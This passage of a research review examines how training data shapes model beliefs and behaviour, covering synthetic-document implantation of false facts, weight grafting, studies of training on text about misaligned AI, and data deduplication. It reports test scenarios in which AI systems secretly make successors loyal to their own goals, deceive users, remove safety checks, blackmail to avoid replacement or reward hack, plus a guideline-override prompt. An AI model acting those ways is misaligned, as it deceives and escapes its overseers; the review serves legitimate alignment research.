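| 0.99 | 103 | 5.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,005 | 7.9 |

In this model, going from 90% to 99.9% confidence makes a fact about a hundred times harder to erase but less than three times harder to overwrite. The gap should be smaller in practice, because common optimizers rescale small gradients and each weight affects many facts. A proper test would run both procedures on the same facts, with known frequencies in the pretraining data, and nobody has done this yet.

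#### Damage from narrow training

Such concentrated training also harms a model's ability to explain its answers, and this harm has little to do with the answers being false. Early in training, Churina and colleagues' models could give relevant explanations for their new false answers, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later, they often kept the false answer but produced repetitive or irrelevant text instead of an explanation.

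The three-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.53 to an average of between 0.37 and 0.41, depending on the share of false passages in its training data. A control model trained without false passages lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17 by late in training, although Churina and colleagues attribute the first model's drop to the false content. Tian and Rizoiu similarly found that a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.4 points after training on false capitals and by 4.1 points after equivalent training on true ones.

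### Implanting a new claim

Researchers also overwrite facts on purpose, often to study how a model would behave if it held a certain belief. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on generated documents. Slocum and colleagues used it to teach models that cakes bake at 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter. They started with documents that were vague about the false claim, contradicted the scenario they were meant to describe, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents, targeting a different feature each time. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with the scenario mattered much more than making them realistic. The apparent credibility of the source also made little difference. Li and colleagues did find that a model preferred facts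 from newspapers, but their model had to choose between two versions of each biography, while these documents all supported the same claim.

A model can be trained to treat a false claim as well established even when the claim appears only in the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a special tag before its document. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a fact without citing the tag as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

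These claims were less stable than those instilled by training a separate model on 10,000 documents about each one. The model with the tag gave up the false claim more readily when a user challenged its answer twice. It did worst on claims that flatly contradicted common knowledge and on claims about events after its training data ended. Entrenchment could explain the first weakness but not the second, because the model had no earlier belief about those events. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that it attributed the claims about later events to the prompt because its training data contained nothing else about them.

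#### Moving a claim between versions of a model

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested a method called grafting, which aims to implant claims in a post-trained model with less damage than training it directly. They trained a base model on synthetic documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the same changes to the post-trained version of the model:

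$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{documents}}$$

A weight change that implants a false claim in a base model still works when added to the post-trained model. Nutter and colleagues tested this with five false claims on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average belief score was 82 out of 100 with the change, compared with 10 without it and 93 when they trained the post-trained model directly. They take this as a sign that such knowledge is largely separate from what post-training changes.

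In a related experiment, post-training failed to remove an implanted claim. Nutter and colleagues added documents about invented organisations and people during midtraining, then post-trained the model on 200,000 examples. The model still gave a probability of about 95% that the organisations and people were real, compared with 53% for a control model. A model trained on the documents after post-training showed the behaviour they described more strongly.

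Direct training on the documents also made models more likely to accept unrelated fiction as real. For example, the probability that the 14-billion-weight model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, or to 25% when the researchers transferred the weight changes instead. A high score for an implanted claim may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to call things real. Testing the model on unrelated fictional names would reveal this.

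### What remains after the answer changes

Tian and Rizoiu's experiments show that parts of a false claim, and some of the damage from learning it, can remain after a model mostly stops giving the false answer. Their bushfire posts put the number of arson arrests at more than 180, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. At one point in training, 22 of 48 replies about the number of people charged said 183. Later only 3 did, but the replies were still usually too high. They compared each reply with cut-offs of 50 and 100, and the number of wrong results rose from 78 out of 96 to 86.

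Models trained on neutral text also answered wrongly in 68 of 96 cases, often with 133, so the posts caused only some of the errors. Even models trained on corrected posts never answered 24 at the end of training.

A model can keep repeating a false claim after the false text is removed from its training data. After Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", the models started their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts. Further training on text that left out the affected countries raised this to 146. However, Chang and colleagues found that models gradually lose newly learned facts as they train on other text, so the outcome may depend on how often a model has seen the false claim and on what the later text contains.

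Training on the true capitals corrected the answers. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. In a follow-up game, each model answered seven questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and a fixed program used only those answers to pick the capital from eight cities.

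The program picked the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. With models that had received the same correction but had never trained on the false statements, it was right 88.4% of the time. The corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. They had not simply reverted to the false capitals, which the program chose on only 25 of 825 boards. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones rather than replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

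These results come from three runs with a small model. In other model families, the correction also harmed models that had never trained on the false statements, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the falsehoods from that of the extra training.

### Entrenchment within a chain of reasoning

Some researchers also use the word "entrenchment" for something that happens while a model reasons, without any change to its weights. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, define it as a tendency to move further towards the view the model started with, whatever the evidence. Bayes' rule rules out such a tendency. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance, but expects to say 70% after more thought, should say 70% now. If $b$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the later change, a Bayesian reasoner satisfies

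$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

To measure departures from this rule, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to many belief changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M b + \varepsilon$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. If $M$ is 0.1, two beliefs that start at 0.2 and 0.8 move apart by an average of 0.06 at each step of reasoning. The researchers tested six models on forecasts, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers, using three kinds of instructions. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for debates about values. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when the score was further from zero.

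Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the positive scores. If a rating of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next one will tend to be lower, which pushes $M$ down. Cautious wording is a more plausible alternative explanation, because a model whose wording is cautious at first and firm only at the end would get a positive score even if its underlying view never changed.

The Martingale Score doesn't measure whether repetition in training makes a claim harder to change. He et al. chose problems that models couldn't solve from memory, and didn't measure how often related claims appeared in the training data. A model's score on a question could be high or zero regardless of how often it had seen the relevant claim in training.

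## Claims about AI and their effect on models

Most of the experiments described so far used claims about the outside world, such as capitals and birth dates. Training data also contain a great deal of text about AI systems, and the model is itself an AI system. It might therefore repeat common claims about AI when asked about itself, such as that its name is ChatGPT, or come to behave as the text says AI systems behave. The frequency of a claim in pretraining data only weakly predicts what models say about themselves, because post-training supplies many of those answers. Text about AI can change a model's behaviour, but the amount of text predicts the effect poorly. The stage of training at which the text appears and its similarity to the test matter more.

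### Models that give another model's name

*Who do LLMs self identify as* describes a test in which 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave another model's name at least once. Such answers made up 8% of the total but less than 1% of the median model's answers, so a minority of models produced most of the wrong names. Most of these names were ChatGPT or Claude. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, and the models mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer.

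Frequency in the training data is an obvious explanation for why some other models call themselves ChatGPT. After ChatGPT was released, much of the text about AI assistants was about it, so "ChatGPT" was a likely next word when an assistant introduced itself. Early cases fit this explanation. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT in 5 of 8 answers, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*.

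Differences between languages also fit this explanation, since each language has its own mix of text about AI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, called itself Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In the test of 190 models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave none in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. But developers may also train a model on its own name mainly in the languages they expect most customers to use, which would produce the same pattern.

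For some models, distillation (training on another model's outputs) is a better explanation than web text. When models in the Kimi K2 family, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. Decoding can't easily turn a modest lead into such consistency, because at the test's temperature of 0.7, a name with one competitor would need a probability of about 89% to appear 95% of the time. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, which reports an earlier test of 102 models, notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI and two other companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. If Kimi models trained on such exchanges, they still learned the name from repetition, but the repeated text was an assistant introducing itself as Claude rather than web pages about Claude.

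Neither explanation covers every case. Claude models sometimes call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, which *Who do LLMs self identify as* describes as hard to explain by distillation. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different names, which suggests that it had not learned any name firmly. Leading questions also produced a different ranking. Models most often answered yes to "Are you Qwen?", followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost never said yes to Llama or Mistral.

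Neither test counted how often each name appears in training data. The OLMo models would allow such a count because their training data are public. Their post-trained versions consistently name ChatGPT when they give a wrong name, so researchers could count how often an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT in the pretraining and post-training data, then remove those passages from one stage at a time.

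Telling a model its name can change its other answers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT and Gemini models tended to associate their own names with positive words. The preference disappeared in a setup where the models didn't reliably identify themselves, and returned when a system prompt told them which model they were.

### Outdated claims about what AI can do

No published study seems to have measured how often models repeat outdated claims about AI, but there is reason to expect that they do. Statements that AI can't do something stay in the corpus after they become false, and old copies can outweigh newer text, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia articles. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests how recent a model's knowledge is by asking about events. It warns that models may mix outdated information into their reasoning, but it doesn't single out claims about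 AI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* lists a case in which GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the text about GPT models in its training data probably described those earlier versions, but nobody has checked whether this caused the error.

Outdated claims could also come from post-training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in the training data of small open models. The phrase "I don't have access", which assistants often say when they can't browse the web or open a file, occurred about 100 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a pretraining corpus, compared with 729 in a set of example conversations for post-training and 1,489 in a set of preferred and rejected answers. If a model with a search tool says that it can't look something up, it may have learned this from conversations written for an older assistant rather than from old web pages. Researchers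 could test this by asking a base model and each of its post-trained versions the same questions about AI's abilities.

### Stock answers on consciousness

When asked whether they are conscious, many assistants reply that, as AI language models, they have no feelings or experiences. Šekrst traced this answer through the training of the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens. The Pile is a corpus compiled before conversations with AI assistants were common online.

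| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The total counts are much closer than these rates. Dolma has about 2.6 trillion tokens, so it contains "as an AI language model" roughly 730 times. The example conversations contain it roughly 1,700 times in only about 0.65 billion tokens. That is little more than twice the total, but almost 10,000 times the density. As with ordinary facts, density seems to matter more than the total. The phrase's position probably matters too, because the conversations train the model to produce it as the assistant.

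Šekrst gave each version of the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability of "feelings" as the next word. She also put questions about its inner life to each version in a plain question-and-answer format:

| Stage | Probability of "feelings" | Answers that claim an inner life | Answers that deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 30% | 41% |
| After example conversations | 25% | 25% | 44% |
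| After preference training | 23% | 12% | 61% |
| Released model | 21% | 8% | 59% |

The probability of the word "feelings" stayed near zero throughout four trillion tokens of pretraining, although Šekrst had expected the model to learn the stock denial from the pretraining data, since Dolma includes some conversations with assistants. The base model could write about chatbots, and 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came in response to prompts that began a story about one. Training on example conversations made the model speak as an assistant by default, and preference training then made claims of consciousness rarer.

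The resulting denial doesn't hold across wordings, so it isn't a settled claim in the sense used here. When the released model was asked "Are you conscious?" in a chat, 23 of 25 answers were denials. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 answers were claims to be conscious. Removing the formatting that marks the assistant's turn raised the share of answers claiming an inner life from 8% to 32%, about the same as in the base model.

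*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which covers a larger and more varied set of models, also points to post-training. It reports questionnaire results from 206 open models, including 67 base models and their post-trained versions. In 62 of the 67 pairs, the post-trained version described more of a pleasant inner life, with qualities such as warmth and absorption. Post-training also suppressed first-person claims to other kinds of experience, though the models still readily attributed these to others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denial in 115 commercially available models and attributes it to training, but doesn't identify the stage responsible.

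Šekrst's results come from a very small model, and developers of leading assistants do much more post-training, sometimes with instructions to express uncertainty. The results also do not show whether any model is conscious. Šekrst argues that if training produces an answer regardless of the model's internal states, a denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a claim of it.

### Training on text about misaligned AI

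Claims about AI may also affect what a model does. Web text includes novels about machines that turn on people and research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model could learn from this text that AI systems tend to act that way, and then do so itself when someone addresses it as an AI. Alex Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

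In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on the unfiltered corpus. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove most documents about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, about 9% of the pretraining corpus, and repeated other documents to replace the lost text. Two more models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems making misaligned choices, and the other's showed them making aligned choices.

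The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned option, and about 2,800 in which it chose the misaligned one. These documents, which included news reports, lectures and film plots, explained why the AI had avoided the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

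Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of them synthetic. All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, with no system prompt for the post-trained models:

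| Text about AI | Synthetic tokens | Base, matched questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | None | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned, at the very end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
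| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned, at the very end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The results are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers questions about what it would do as an AI. Aligned text had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions and mostly persisted through post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the small rise after post-training to the subject of its safety examples, which mainly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

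Only the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models measures the effect of ordinary text about AI. In the base models, the gap on matched questions was 14 percentage points. After post-training, it was 4 points with no system prompt but almost 10 points with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". Addressing the model as an AI seems to bring back some of what it learned from text about AI. The filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as warnings and horror stories, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap.

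### Where more repetition had less effect

Several of these results contradict the idea that a more frequent claim has a greater effect. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned text throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on matched questions and did not change it on held-out questions. Nearly the same number of aligned documents lowered the rate by 36 points on matched questions. If the model made each choice as often as it appeared in documents about the situation, the misaligned text should also have moved it much further towards the misaligned option.

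The unfiltered model hadn't reached a ceiling, because the late documents raised misaligned choices to 74%. Forgetting can't explain the small effect either. The model trained on misaligned text throughout received the same half billion tokens during midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus ten times as much beforehand, yet it made fewer misaligned choices (51% against 67%).

The model's rate of misaligned choices also fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its training data hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues can't explain this. By midtraining the model may have predicted such documents so well that further ones hardly changed its weights. That would explain a weak effect, but not a fall. Some of the difference could also be chance, because the researchers could afford only one training run for each version.

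After post-training, the model trained with misaligned text throughout made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Both models given misaligned text late in training made such choices more often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research to suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

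Aligned text was also effective in smaller amounts when it was added late. A post-trained model made misaligned choices 15% of the time when half a billion tokens of aligned text were added at the very end, and 13% of the time when eleven times as much was spread throughout training. Adding half a billion tokens during midtraining instead was less effective, at 24%, so timing mattered even within the late stages.

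The content of the added text also mattered. In another comparison using the filtered corpus, the researchers added 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be mainly because those documents resemble the test questions. They also point out that many of the tokens in a story describe plot and scenery.

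### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues used small models and no reasoning training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, which rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The researchers left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

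On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on aligned documents chose the aligned option most often and the copy trained on misaligned documents chose it least often, as expected. But the differences between copies were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned option much more often than the original models had. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

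The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which covered subjects such as deceiving users, removing safety checks and blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on five of them. The aligned copy did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third copy on all seven tests. More reasoning training improved scores on all but the blackmail test.

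The researchers also tested the models on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. Some tasks gave the model a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average results across these tasks didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have improved chat scores by making alignment more salient to the model. If so, the scores improved because of the documents' topic, not the claim they repeated about how AI behaves. The documents may instead have helped the models recognise when they were being tested, a possibility the researchers didn't check.

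These results don't contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose held-out questions had the same format and author (Claude) as the matched ones. In both studies, the documents changed answers to questions of that kind. OpenAI found no consistent effect on less similar tests, but it tried only one set of documents, in a modest quantity and after pretraining, so it didn't test whether earlier or more varied text would have had a wider effect.

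### Does post-training outweigh pretraining?

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems come to pursue their own goals, was one source for the questions used by Tice and colleagues. Some readers objected that publishing such scenarios could help cause the behaviour they warn about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude, for example, behaves much more like the helpful assistant it was trained to be than like the robots of science fiction. The group expects this influence to shrink further as developers spend more of their computation on reasoning training, but acknowledges that it has no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computation to its influence.

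The group's main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Hu and others at Anthropic. They trained one version of Claude on invented documents in which Claude often reward hacks, meaning it cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task, and another on documents in which Claude never does this. The first version cheated more. Any later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, though a slight increase remained in one condition. The group also points out that fine-tuning on such documents makes them far more salient than text scattered through a pretraining corpus.

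Tice and colleagues' results support this last point, since misaligned text had a much larger effect when it came late. They give less support to the broader claim that post-training dominates, because models given the same post-training still made misaligned choices between 13% and 46% of the time, depending on what text about AI they had seen and when. Post-training aimed directly at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed that range, but the researchers didn't try it.

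The effect of a small set of documents introduced late in training can fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

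The AI Futures Project also argues that one more scenario adds very little to the existing text about AI, and that developers could filter out such text if it proved harmful. These experiments don't contradict the first point. Even removing nearly all discussion of AI with the keyword filter changed scores on matched questions by only 4 to 10 points after post-training, so the effect of a single document is probably too small to measure.

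### The character the assistant plays

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, could explain how text about AI affects an assistant. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, because recognising who is speaking helps it predict what comes next. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, or a mixture of them, as the assistant. Joshi and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why a model might treat a group of sources as truthful. If the persona selection model is right, a claim about AI affects behaviour to the extent that the assistant draws on the AI characters in the training data. This fits the finding that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was larger when the system prompt called them AI assistants.

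Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to put a suitable character into the training data from the start. They added reflections of about 53 tokens each to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, which made the reflections about 0.55% of the training text. Each reflection began with a special token that marked the assistant as the speaker, then commented on the document in the first person according to a written set of values. One three-billion-parameter model saw the reflections throughout pretraining, while another saw the same reflections only during midtraining. Both then trained on example conversations that expressed the same values.

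The model that saw the reflections from the start followed the written values more closely. It also chose the risky, misaligned option about 19 percentage points less often on moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training data. Late reflections did not improve the model's choices on these dilemmas, but they were enough to make it more resistant to prompts designed to get round its safety training. In a model about half the size, trained on a fifth as much text, the advantage of early reflections on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

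Early training therefore worked best here, while late text had the largest effect on Tice and colleagues' base models. The kind of test may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues asked questions closely related to their documents. The dilemmas were further from the training data, as were OpenAI's chat and agentic tests, where late text also had no consistent effect. Late text may be enough to change answers in situations it describes, while values learned throughout pretraining carry over more widely. Nobody has tested this by inserting the same documents early and late and asking both kinds of question.

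Post-training still had to connect the assistant with the character. When Minder and colleagues post-trained on ordinary answers instead of ones that expressed the chosen values, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. But the values didn't come only from post-training. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values, the model with early reflections still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate, whereas a model without reflections never cited them.

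In tests, the smaller model answered questions about the written values little better after training on third-person reflections than after training without reflections. Text in which the assistant speaks may therefore shape the assistant more than text that describes it. The model also learned the stock denial of consciousness when it trained on text in which the assistant speaks.

### Claims about the people who use AI

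Claims about other subjects can also change how a model behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic documents about why people use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another, while the tasks and settings stayed the same.

The copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a game in which a player can send some of \$10 to a partner, who receives triple the amount sent and may return part of it. Given a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, this copy sent an average of \$0.08 when the partner was a person and \$7.19 when it was a random device. The difference was smaller for an OLMo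 model, which sent \$1.50 to the person and \$3.50 to the device.

In another test, five models shared a simulated fishing lake and had to keep it from running out of fish for 12 months. Groups of five original models always succeeded. When one member was a copy trained on documents about exploitative users, all 15 groups failed. When it was a copy trained on the misaligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, 5 of 15 groups succeeded. In this test, claims about users harmed cooperation more than claims about AI did. The copy trained on the misaligned-AI documents endorsed the claim that users are exploitative only 7.8% of the time, so the two copies had learned different things.

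When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training tokens, the model said it agreed with their claim 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. But at 1% it still sent an average of \$4.38 to a stranger with no record, and it sent \$3.51 even when the documents made up all of the training tokens. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap between a model's direct answers and its choices in a game. Kumar and colleagues trained a finished assistant on the documents, so their results don't show whether the effects would survive full post-training.

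### Is a claim about AI a special case?

Models seem to learn claims about AI the same way they learn claims about capitals or invented people. Density, timing and context matter for all of them. But developers write many post-training examples about the assistant itself and hardly any about the capital of Australia. Pretraining frequency should therefore predict a finished model's answers about its own name or consciousness less well than its answers about geography.

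A claim about AI can also describe the role that the model plays, which lets it affect the model's behaviour more directly. The same may be true of claims about any other role. Researchers could train one model on documents in which AI systems deceive their clients, and another on the same documents with estate agents instead. They could then tell each model that it is an AI, tell it that it is an estate agent, or give it no role, and measure how often it deceives a client. If each model deceives mainly in the role its documents described, claims about AI matter because assistants are often told that they are AI. If the documents about AI also affect a model that has been told it is an estate agent, or has been given no role, claims about AI have a special influence.

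## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

Developers usually deduplicate a corpus before pretraining, which means removing repeated text. They do it mainly to save computation and to stop models from reproducing web pages verbatim, but it also changes how often each claim appears in the training data. Most methods compare strings of characters or words, so they can reduce a news agency article on ten thousand websites to a single copy but leave nearly all the passages in which ten thousand people make the same claim in their own words.

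### How the methods find copies

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short number, called a hash. Identical texts always get the same hash, and different texts almost never share one. A program hashes every document and deletes any whose hash it has already seen. According to *Dolma* (2024), checking for repeated web addresses removed 53.2% of the documents collected for that open corpus. Checking for repeated text then removed 14.9% of the remaining documents, including news articles that several online newspapers had published. But even one extra comma changes the hash, so a copy with a new date at the top survives.

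Shared-substring removal looks for long passages that recur in otherwise different documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined all their documents into one long string and sorted its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end. In "banana", sorting puts "ana" next to "anana", which shows that "ana" occurs twice. One pass through the sorted list finds every repeated passage, and they deleted repeats of 50 tokens or more. They warn that websites often repeat the lines that credit a source, so this method can delete the credit for a claim that stays in the data.

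MinHash finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It usually starts by listing every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Comparing every pair among billions of documents this way would take too long, so MinHash estimates similarity from hashes. It hashes every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. The smallest hash across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences, and the documents have the same smallest hash only if it comes from a sequence they share. The chance of a match is therefore $s$.

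The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers each. It treats two documents as copies if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$, so the chance that the program catches the pair is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which needs far more computation but separates copies from other documents more sharply:

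| Similarity | Caught with 14 bands of 8 | Caught with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 7 million | Practically never |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.99% |

A free paraphrase has few five-word sequences in common with the original, so its similarity may be 0.1 or less and MinHash will almost never catch it. Even replacing every tenth word of an article breaks half of its five-word sequences. This lowers the similarity to about one third, and the 14-band version catches only 0.2% of such pairs. Yet in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, a passage with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed more than half as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

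Semantic deduplication is meant to catch paraphrases. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, applied SemDeDup, a semantic deduplication method, to 21 million web pages about manufacturing. They computed an embedding for each page, sorted the pages into 1,000 groups, and deleted pages closer than a set distance to another page in their group. Together with an earlier MinHash step, this removed about 80% of the pages, and the model trained on the rest did slightly better on manufacturing tasks.

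An embedding of a whole page carries little information about any one sentence in it. If a history of a town and a guide to its pubs give the same wrong date for the town hall, semantic deduplication would keep both. It could also treat two accounts of the town hall as duplicates when they differ only in the date they give.

### A tenfold fall in recited text

The study by Lee and colleagues helped make thorough deduplication standard. They worked mainly with C4, whose developers had already tried to remove repeats. The dataset still contained one 61-word sentence of advice on wedding design 61,036 times, and one group of near-copies had 250,933 members.

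"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion weights trained on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one made with MinHash and the other by removing repeated substrings. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.189% with the MinHash version and 0.138% with the substring version, both less than a tenth of the original rate. The models trained on deduplicated data generally predicted new text at least as well, but did worse on test documents that had copies in the original training set.

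Carlini and colleagues later tested the same models and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation, but they point out that any method fast enough for such large corpora will miss some copies. The benefit was smaller for the Pythia models, which have versions trained on the Pile with and without deduplication. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the deduplicated versions memorised only slightly less, and suggests that this may be because they went through their smaller corpus one and a half times.

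### Within each crawl or across all of them

Common Crawl takes repeated snapshots of the web, so the same page can appear in dozens of them. Penedo and colleagues had 96 snapshots and expected that removing copies across all of them would give the best training data. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting whatever matched a document they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 350 billion of those tokens, scored little better on standard benchmarks than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

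Next, they removed copies only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of this larger corpus scored clearly higher. It matched a model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus whose developers had removed copies with both MinHash and substring matching.

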